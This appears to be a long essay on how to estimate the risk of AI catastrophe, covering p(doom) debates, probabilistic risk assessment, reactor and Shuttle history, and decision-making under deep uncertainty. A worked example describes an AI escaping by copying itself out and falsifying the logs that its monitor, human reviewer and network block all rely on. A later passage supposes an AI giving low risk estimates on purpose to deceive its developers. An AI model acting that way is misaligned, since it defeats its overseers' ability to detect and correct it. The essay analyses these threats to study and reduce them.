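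Supporters of restrictions can reply that their case rests on claims about how companies train AI, what the systems do in tests and what has already gone wrong, and that the probability only summarises how worrying they find all this. If so, the argument from legitimacy depends on whether a reasonable person could look at the evidence and remain unconcerned.

The people who would bear the risk can also ask for reasons. If a company's product might kill bystanders, an assurance that the risk is negligible is as unsupported as a forecast of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of justification on whoever wants to restrict the company, but the law sometimes puts it on the company. A drug maker, for example, has to show that a drug is acceptably safe before selling it.

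The argument is also weaker against policies that restrict nobody. In September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, announced an institute for mathematicians to work on AI safety. Gowers joined its advisory panel because he did not know how worried he should be and wanted more people to think about the question. He adds that if mathematicians cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

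Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of arithmetic because, if the outcome is bad enough, almost any probability justifies almost any measure. The same happens in Pascal's wager, where an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God is. The 0.1% is also a guess. If it means a thousandth of a 1% risk rather than a tenth of a percentage point, the expected saving falls from eight million lives to about 80,000. But the institute doesn't restrict anyone, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want more funding for research on AI risks. Uncertainty about the risk is a decent reason to study it, even if the estimate of eight million is worthless.

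### What people do with the figures

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the claim by defenders of numbers that they communicate better than words. Their counterexample is Lina Khan, who as head of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label. They argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But Khan's figure also revealed how differently she and her critics used the word "optimist", which the word alone would not have shown.

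Harford is concerned more with what people want from the figures than with whether they are accurate. People can use forecasts to make small talk, get attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, had little success with his method but did well by advertising the forecasts that came true. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't seriously consider whether people would use mainframes or laptops and game consoles.

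Harford doubts that swapping p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI. The public reaction to Hubinger's post is some evidence that such estimates can start a conversation, though not necessarily a good one. Gowers asks whether he could face his young grandson without making a big effort to reduce the risk if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years.

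### Whether the errors lean upward

Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates probably err on the high side, a bias that averaging many of them would not remove. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. People who work on AI safety can show commitment by stating a high p(doom). Forecasting also attracts many effective altruists, whose movement aims to do the most good possible and has long worried about extinction. Evidence seldom shifts these starting views. The report on the 2022 tournament found that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading each other.

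Their other reason is that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens. The penalty for overestimating a rare event is so small that, by their calculation, it could take around a hundred million forecasts to show that a forecaster does so habitually. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range.

This overstates the incentive. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The announcement with the best expected score is the mean,

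$$\frac{0.1\% + 1\% + 10\%}{3} = 3.7\%$$

which is well above the middle value of 1% but also well below 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the incentive is to report the mean, and suggest that the median may be closer to what people intuitively call their true belief. For a decision, though, the mean is the right figure. Across 3,000 cases split evenly between the three risks, about 111 would end in catastrophe, which is 3.7%. The scoring rule is not inflating anything here.

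The wording of the question may matter far more. titotal reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates, who gave percentages, and a follow-up that asked people to complete "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. These were the median answers:

| Question format | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
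|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | 2% |
| "1 in X", after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

For AI, the answers differ by a factor of 600,000 depending on the format. titotal attributes this mostly to anchoring, the tendency to stay near the first number that comes to mind. People asked for a percentage think of figures between 1 and 100, while people shown the odds of lightning strikes and lottery wins think of one in a million. At least one format must produce huge errors, but the experiment can't show which. It also tested members of the public, and people who have thought about AI for years may be harder to anchor.

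titotal also describes a false kind of humility. A man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes might think it arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone will not have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, and so say 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his answer 700 times too high. Knowing little about an event doesn't make it likely.

Other errors push estimates down. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by multiplying together a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate who survives one stage has shown some strength and is more likely to survive the next. If the chance were 50% at the first stage and 80% at each of the other five, the total would be 16%. People who break AI catastrophe into stages can make the same mistake if they forget that each estimate should assume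 the earlier stages have happened.

titotal's list also includes normalcy bias, which is expecting the future to resemble the present, and the ostrich effect, which is avoiding information that might be distressing. Gowers gives a candid example of the second. He had resisted reading about extinction risk because he feared that it would force him to face moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. Selection can work in this direction too, since people who think AI is too dangerous to build may refuse to work at the companies building it.

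Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons to think forecasters underestimate the risk less persuasive, and they set those reasons aside because people use high estimates to justify restrictions. They think whoever wants a restriction must defend the estimate behind it. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who must make a case to the public, but it doesn't help determine whether the forecasts are too high or too low. Nobody has measured how large any of these biases is in expert forecasts of AI catastrophe.

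### Predicting what nobody knows yet

Some sceptics hold that no amount of evidence could make these forecasts reliable. They rely on an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper, which Masrani sets out in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will come to know, since anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

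The physicist David Deutsch, interviewed by Walker in *Against Bayesianism*, said that someone in 1900 forecasting future energy production would have left out nuclear power. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could produce energy. Even a forecaster who somehow knew about nuclear power might have wrongly predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, because they could not have foreseen an environmental movement that opposed it.

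Deutsch applies the argument to probabilities as well. Zender quotes him as writing that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" where new knowledge will make a significant difference. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* uses the same reasoning against AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. It treats this limit on prediction as logical rather than practical.

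The argument holds for the content of a discovery, but it doesn't rule out giving a probability that someone will make a discovery of a certain kind. In 1900, when nobody could have described a nuclear reactor, someone could still have given a 30% chance that physics would produce a major new source of energy within 50 years. Similarly, a beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without foreseeing the moves. Deutsch could reply that no good explanation supports the 30%. That may be true, but this is Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that the evidence is missing, and the evidence can improve.

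Popper himself allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, relied on this in a reply to Masrani, arguing that AI and climate forecasts are both predictions of what will happen if something else continues, and differ only in difficulty. Masrani answers that climate forecasts use physical laws, which always hold, while the steady fall in the cost of computing is a trend, and trends stop. This distinction is good, but a climate projection for 2100 also requires a guess about future emissions, which depend on inventions and politics.

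Even sympathetic readers find the strongest version of the argument hard to defend. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani rejects the claim that human behaviour is unpredictable, because people predict it all the time. *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* notes that Deutsch himself makes detailed predictions about future technology. If the argument did succeed, it would count equally against optimistic forecasts, since nobody can foresee the discoveries that would make AI safe.

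### If nobody knows, nobody knows that the risk is low

The same problem arises for Narayanan and Kapoor. Their 2024 essay ends by advising governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. They can fairly say that they give no number, but their advice still depends on a view about how large the risk is and what changes it. If no method supports a figure of 10%, none supports treating the risk as negligible either.

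Narayanan and Kapoor defend that view in more detail in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish risks that might turn out to be zero from risks that are real but unpredictable. The asteroid YR4 is an example of the first kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade is an example of the second kind, because more observation would not settle whether war will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment (AI pursuing unintended goals, with disastrous results) in the same group as the asteroid, and call it speculative.

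This is a good argument for research, but research could also show that the risk is high. Astronomers had seven years to watch the asteroid YR4 before the possible impact. For a forecast that ends in 2031, the value of research depends largely on whether researchers can settle the question before a company builds a dangerous system.

For now, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Few people who worry about extinction would object to these. Policies such as encouraging open models are more difficult because, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, they could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue such policies cautiously while preparing to change course.

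Suppose such a policy brings a benefit of 1 if AI stays controllable and a loss of 50 if it does not. The policy then has positive expected value only if the chance of uncontrollable AI is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject both the invented numbers and the method, partly because they doubt that anyone can quantify the value of freedom. But it is hard to see why they would accept the policy, even cautiously, unless they thought uncontrollable AI fairly unlikely in the near future.

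Kapoor and Narayanan's most recent contribution, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, relies much less on doubts about probability. It responds to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), in which the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is a normal technology and argued that its unforeseen dangers justify extraordinary rules on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that an intervention needs stronger justification the more of these features it has.

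They then argue that controls on AI would work badly. Nuclear controls are at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck and rivals can catch up within months. They would build resilience instead, for example by finding security flaws in hospitals and power grids and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They concede that the transition will not be smooth by default, that restricting access might help in the short run, and that the US government has done little to build resilience. Someone who puts the risk of an AI-assisted bioweapon at 10% could accept all of this. Deep uncertainty could also be a reason to hurry. *Radical Optionality* says that it makes delay tempting "but delay carries its own risks".

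The 2026 essay is about people misusing AI. For AI that acts against people on its own, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on their 2025 claim that many of the same defences would help. That claim is plausible for an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, but much less so for the takeover Christiano fears, since by then people could do little to stop the AI systems.

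## The case for calculating risk from a model of how failure happens

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Engineers often estimate risks with less than a good theory. They may never have seen a reactor of a given design melt down, but they may still know how often its pumps fail to start and its valves stick. Probabilistic risk assessment uses the chances of these failures to calculate the chance of an accident they could cause. Applied to AI, it would replace a single guess about catastrophe with many smaller estimates, which people could check and dispute one at a time.

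### From component failures to a total

An assessor first lists the initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and estimates how often each happens. For each one, the assessor draws an event tree, which branches at every safeguard according to whether it works or fails. The chance of following a particular path through the tree is the product of the probabilities along it, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If path $k$ starts with an event that happens $f_k$ times a year, the expected number of disasters a year is

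$$F = \sum_k f_k \prod_j P(\text{step } j \text{ of path } k \mid \text{the steps before it})$$

where the sum covers every path that ends in disaster. A fault tree works in the other direction. It starts from one failure, such as a loss of cooling, and traces back the combinations of faults that could cause it.

This example uses invented numbers. A company wants to know how often a copy of its most capable AI system might escape its control. It identifies two ways this could start. The company has an automated monitor, a human reviewer who reads the AI's activity logs, and a block on large transfers out of its network.

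| Initiating event | Times a year | Monitor misses it | Reviewer misses it | Network block fails | Escapes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI tries to copy itself out | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.001 |
| An intruder tries to steal it | 0.1 | 20% | no review | 10% | 0.002 |

The total is 0.003 escapes a year, or about a 1.5% chance of at least one in five years. An escaped copy is not yet a catastrophe, so a full tree would also cover what the copy does next and whether anyone can stop it.

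The first row assumes that the three safeguards fail independently. Suppose instead that in one attempt out of 100 the AI falsifies the logs, that all three safeguards rely on those logs, and that all three then fail together. Each safeguard still misses 10% of attempts overall, so in the other 99 attempts it must miss about 9.1%. The chance that all three fail is now

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.091^3 \approx 0.0107$$

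which is more than ten times the original 0.001. The five-year chance of an escape rises from 1.5% to about 6%. If the AI falsifies the logs in five attempts out of 100, it rises to 23%. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the problem, because each one would still show a 10% failure rate.

In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to some cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled many safety systems at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and the operators had to improvise to keep the reactor cool.

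### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

The US Atomic Energy Commission began the first full-scale assessment of this kind in 1972. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's safety advisers, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulating reactors, published the study in October 1975. The team had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. The NRC said in its press release that a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being fatally injured in a reactor accident.

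After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were too narrow. The study had given its final probability an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, and the reviewers said they had no time to work out a better figure. The study had based some inputs on only a few data points and had not dealt adequately with common-cause failures. But it had also given no credit for operators who improvise, as they did at Browns Ferry, which would make the estimate too high. The reviewers called one statistical adjustment "arbitrary, unnecessary, and plain wrong", and said there would have been an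 outcry if it had lowered the estimated risk instead of raising it.

Defenders of the study also thought its error bounds were too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average figure was probably 12 times too high, but that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman told Congress that the commission did not regard the study's figure for overall risk as reliable, but supported wider use of the method (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC told its staff that they could use the method to compare accident sequences or designs, but not to estimate the absolute chance that a subsystem would fail unless they had adequate data.

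This was a sensible distinction, because the study had been better at ranking accidents than at estimating the total risk. It had found that small coolant leaks, human errors and disturbances to normal running contributed a lot to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Six months after their review, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted.

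The Space Shuttle shows what can happen when people skip the calculation or ignore its inputs. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Challenger in January 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one.

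Feynman tried to work out the risk from its parts. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that careful inspection might get the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three failures in the second half. From this record, Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise, though he had no idea what it would be. A flight used each engine for about 500 seconds, so this came to 1 in 500 per engine per flight, before counting the known faults.

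NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and about 39% if the engineers had been right. Feynman collected these estimates after the first loss, Challenger, and that loss may have influenced the engineers. But NASA lost one more Shuttle in the next 110 flights, which is about what the engineers would have expected.

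*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses Challenger to answer people who say that forecasts of AI catastrophe have no objective basis. It argues that the two cases differ only in degree, because the Challenger engineers also lacked large statistical trials and had to rely on expert judgement. That is true, but 2,900 rocket flights and 16 engine failures give far more evidence than anyone has about losing control of a superintelligent AI.

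### When the argument itself may be wrong

Sometimes a theory seems to show that a disaster cannot happen. In 1942 physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, setting off a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. They calculated that the air would radiate heat away faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. They were right, but until the first test in 1945 they had to rely on an argument that could have contained a mistake.

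Nuclear weapons designers did make a serious mistake nine years later, which *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes. Los Alamos National Laboratory predicted that the Castle Bravo test of March 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

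Ord and his co-authors point out that a safety calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, disaster is unlikely, so we give that one in a thousand as well. The total is

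$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw may even be generous. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

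They apply this to particle colliders. Some people feared that a collider might create a clump of strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in space without destroying the stars. A 1999 analysis used this to put the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State below two in a billion per year. But the analysis had about 30 steps. Even if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

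The argument did turn out to have a gap, which the experts who wrote and relied on the safety report had missed. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument did not allow for the fact that only survivors can look back on a past without catastrophe. Their corrected argument put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, so missing the gap had not meant missing a serious danger.

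The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was better because it used several arguments in turn. The first was that any black hole the collider made would evaporate immediately. If black holes were stable instead, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If stable black holes were neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or be of a kind that would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. An error in one argument would not undermine the others unless they shared it.

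Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote that safety case, has spoken of probabilities below $10^{-40}$, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that sure that their argument contains no mistake. But correcting for that possibility also requires the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. That chance may be small, since a flaw in a proof of safety doesn't make the danger likely, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is.

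For AI, nobody has a failure model that deserves 99.9% confidence, so the formula works differently. The table compares some cases.

| Model's figure | Chance the model is wrong | Chance of disaster if it is wrong | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.99% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.55% |
| 1% | 50% | 10% | 5.5% |

A small chance that a failure model is wrong can add much more to the estimate than a tiny risk the model calculates, but it barely changes a large one. In the last two rows, the same model leads to estimates that differ by a factor of ten, depending on what the forecaster would believe without it. So a forecaster who gives the model a 50% chance of being right still needs a subjective probability of catastrophe in case it is wrong.

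### Failure models for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the reactor method transfers badly to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into parts with known failure rates, such as transformers and breakers, but nobody can divide a neural network that way. An AI system might also find a way around its safeguards that the assessor did not anticipate. In the paper's version of the method, assessors work through the system's capabilities and trace how each could lead to harm. They then choose bands for likelihood and severity, each about a factor of ten wide, and write down their assumptions. This avoids the false precision of a single figure, although an assessor can still choose the wrong band.

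The most detailed numerical attempt so far covers cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each one estimates

$$\text{annual damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

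They calculated an attack's chance of success by splitting the attack into up to 14 steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and multiplying the chances of completing each step given the one before. They first used incident reports and case studies to estimate the damage without useful AI. They then asked how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks (standard tests of ability).

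No data connect a benchmark score to the number of ransomware attacks, so this last part relies on judgement. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, so Murray and colleagues collected human estimates only for that one. For the other eight scenarios, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates while playing five different experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

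The AI systems available in October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Those two estimates fell partly because Claude reasoned that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. Claude also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average by removing high values, a reason unrelated to hacking. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and the systems of December 2026 are much more capable than the ones they studied.

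On the ransomware scenario, which Claude and human experts both estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined, so if the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are all 70% too low, the total is too low by a factor of $1/0.3^3$, or 37. The experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times Claude's.

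Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested language models more thoroughly. They had five simulated experts give estimates, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasons and then revise. Human panels follow the same steps in a Delphi study, but an assessment of five US nuclear plants needed several hundred experts over several years. To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asked a simulated panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. Panels simulated by the two strongest models were off by about 5 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other scores was off by 12 to 20. The simulated experts were overconfident, though. The ranges they called plausible contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

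This is good evidence that language models can estimate quantities close to ones that people have already measured, but a model of catastrophe needs quantities that are not close to any of those. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated three studies of human experts with simulated panels, the panels differed most from the humans on forecasts far into the future and on open-ended counts, where the humans were also least certain.

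Another problem is circularity, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) raises in its account of a workshop with 22 experts. If an AI system estimates how dangerous AI systems are, its errors may be related to the danger, and a system capable of deceiving its developers could give low figures on purpose. The assessment and the safeguards could then fail from a common cause, in the sense used in the worked example.

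### What the total means when the list is incomplete

All these models leave out a lot. Murray and colleagues measure harm in dollars and estimate the average loss, so their results don't give the chance of an extreme loss. They exclude completely new kinds of attack and don't cover AI systems that act on their own. Jackson and colleagues note that loss of control has no standard list of steps like the one cybersecurity has for attacks. Most models also describe a single moment, but a forecast to the end of 2031 has to cover five years in which attackers, defenders and AI systems all change.

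Adding steps to a model doesn't necessarily improve it. Going from five uncertain inputs to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from ten to 45. Most current models treat all the inputs as independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

Reactor assessors faced the same problem of missing paths. Lewis and colleagues wrote that no event tree can be complete, and that the important task is to show that the missing paths add only a little to the risk. By 1978 reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years without a core melt. This record limited the rate of melts by all paths, listed or not, to less than about 100 times the study's figure. Some reviewers concluded that the missing paths could at most multiply the risk by a small factor, while others had a "nagging uncertainty".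 A few years of experience with capable AI, during which the systems have changed every few months, gives no comparable limit on what next year's systems might do.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they miss some paths. That holds only if the estimates for the listed paths aren't too high. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, and they don't model how defenders would respond, so their totals could overstate the damage from familiar attacks. The totals could also leave out the damage from unfamiliar attacks, so they aren't a reliable upper or lower bound.

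Suppose the listed paths to an AI catastrophe by the end of 2031 add up to 1%. That total is a good forecast if the missing paths add only 0.1%, but far too low if they add 20%. Feynman could estimate the risk of unforeseen failures from 16 earlier engine failures, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes having one group write detailed disaster scenarios and insurance underwriters put probabilities on them. This would probably make the list longer, but nobody would know how much risk it still left out.

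A failure model can still help people choose between safeguards. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give very different estimates of the damage but show the same one of three measures reducing it most. Suppose again that the AI trying to copy itself out falsifies the logs in one attempt out of 100. Halving the reviewer's error rate in the other 99 attempts would reduce escapes by this route by only about 3%. If the company instead made the network block work without the logs, and the block still missed 10% of attempts, these escapes would fall by more than 80%. The company can know that the second measure is better for this route without knowing how many other routes it has missed.

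## The case for ranges and scenarios instead of one number

People who prefer ranges and scenarios think that when we know very little, a single probability hides that. If a company can choose between two safeguards without knowing its total risk, perhaps governments can make some decisions about AI the same way.

This view relies on a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk, where people know the probabilities (as in roulette), and uncertainty, where they do not. Ramsey and de Finetti seemed to remove the distinction by arguing that a person's choices between bets reveal a probability for any event. In 1961 the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described bets for which this doesn't work.

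### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball without looking. You choose between bets 1 and 2, and then between bets 3 and 4.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The most common answers are bet 1 and bet 4. Bet 1 has a one in three chance of winning and bet 4 has a two in three chance, while the chances for bets 2 and 3 depend on the unknown mix. But if you choose bet 1 because it is more likely to win, you must think red more likely than black. If you choose bet 4 for the same reason, then

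$$P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow})$$

so you must also think black more likely than red. No set of probabilities fits both choices.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from these choices, even approximately, although people make them deliberately. He had tried the bets on leading economists and statisticians and let them reconsider. Paul Samuelson's choices fitted a set of probabilities, but Leonard Savage's violated his own axioms, and he stuck to them.

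This is good evidence that the choices are not just slips. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions another explanation. People may assume that anyone offering a bet has some advantage, such as having filled the urn. Someone who suspects this could choose bets 1 and 4 and still have ordinary probabilities.

Ellsberg also proposed a rule that fits the common choices. You value a bet on your best estimate of the mix and again on the least favourable mix you consider possible, then average the two values, giving the best estimate more weight the more you trust it. Suppose your best estimate is 30 black and 30 yellow, and you weight the two values equally. Bet 1 is then worth $33. Bet 2 is worth only $17, because there might be no black balls. Bet 3 is worth $50 and bet 4 is worth $67.

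### A range of probabilities

Imprecise probability represents a person's belief with a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests thinking of the set as a committee whose members each have one probability and update it on new evidence in the ordinary way. For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of one third, but their probabilities for black range from zero to two thirds.

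Steele (2007) points out in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* that this makes the common choices permissible but doesn't explain why anyone should prefer them. To prefer them, a person also needs some attitude towards unknown odds, such as dislike.

A range can also arise when someone knows the parts of a problem but not how they are related. Suppose an automated monitor and a human reviewer each miss 10% of an AI system's attempts to escape. If $p$ and $q$ are the two chances of a miss, the chance that both miss the same attempt satisfies

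$$\max(0,\ p + q - 1) \le P(\text{both miss}) \le \min(p, q)$$

which here means anything from 0 to 10%, while independent misses would give 1%.

With a range, a forecaster can also distinguish a coin nobody has tested (0% to 100%) from one known to be fair (exactly 50%). Defenders of single numbers reply that they can show the difference by saying how far new evidence, such as ten heads in a row, would move each probability. This is reasonable, and a range can also mislead readers about the amount of evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the range may be wide even though there is plenty of evidence. Some of the disagreement about AI probably comes from conflicting evidence too.

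### Deciding without one probability

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a safeguard would halve that loss. One government would lose 0.05 units by adopting the safeguard. Another can get the same protection only by delaying AI systems, and would lose 1 unit by doing so. Each government compares its safeguard with doing nothing.

| Policy | Loss if no catastrophe | Loss if catastrophe |
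|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Safeguard without delay | 0.05 | 50.05 |
| Safeguard with delay | 1 | 51 |

The simplest rule that needs no probabilities is to choose the policy with the best worst case. Doing nothing could lose 100 units, while either safeguard could lose only about half that, so under this rule both governments should act. But they should also accept any loss of up to 50 units for the safeguard, even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion.

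A government could instead minimise its largest regret, where regret is how much more a policy loses than the better policy in the same future. Delay has a regret of 1 if no catastrophe happens and 0 if one does. Doing nothing has a regret of 49 if a catastrophe happens, so minimising the largest regret means choosing delay. This rule is less extreme than the worst-case rule because it excludes any safeguard that loses more than 25 units.

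Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, a method for finding a policy that does acceptably across many futures. Analysts simulate each policy under a wide range of assumptions, find the futures in which it does badly and try to improve it. Here is a very small version for the government considering delay. It uses three probabilities of catastrophe and includes the possibility that the safeguard cuts the loss by only 10%. The entries compare the expected loss from delay with that from doing nothing.

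| Chance of catastrophe | Safeguard cuts the loss by 10% | Safeguard cuts the loss by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | delay is 0.97 worse | delay is 0.85 worse |
| 2% | delay is 0.80 worse | equal |
| 10% | equal | delay is 4 better |

If "acceptable" means within 1 unit of the better policy, delay is acceptable in all six futures, and doing nothing fails in one. If it means within 0.5 units, each policy fails in at least one future. The analysts could then try a third policy of spending 0.1 units to prepare for a delay and starting it only if warning signs show the risk is close to 10%. If the signs are reliable, this policy is never more than 0.1 units worse than the better of the other two.

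Sarma and colleagues recommend warning signs of this kind, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. They also admit that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, there may be little time to collect evidence before the most important decisions. So a plan that relies on warning signs is riskier for a five-year forecast than for one that runs to 2050.

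Robust decision making still requires some judgement about probability, because someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. If the analysts had left out the 10% row, doing nothing would have been at least as good as delay in every remaining future.

### When a range is enough

A range can settle a decision if all of it lies on one side of the break-even probability. In the example, the safeguard saves an expected $0.5 \times p \times 100 = 50p$ units, where $p$ is the chance of catastrophe. It is worth buying if $p$ is above 0.1% when it costs 0.05 units, or above 2% when it costs 1 unit.

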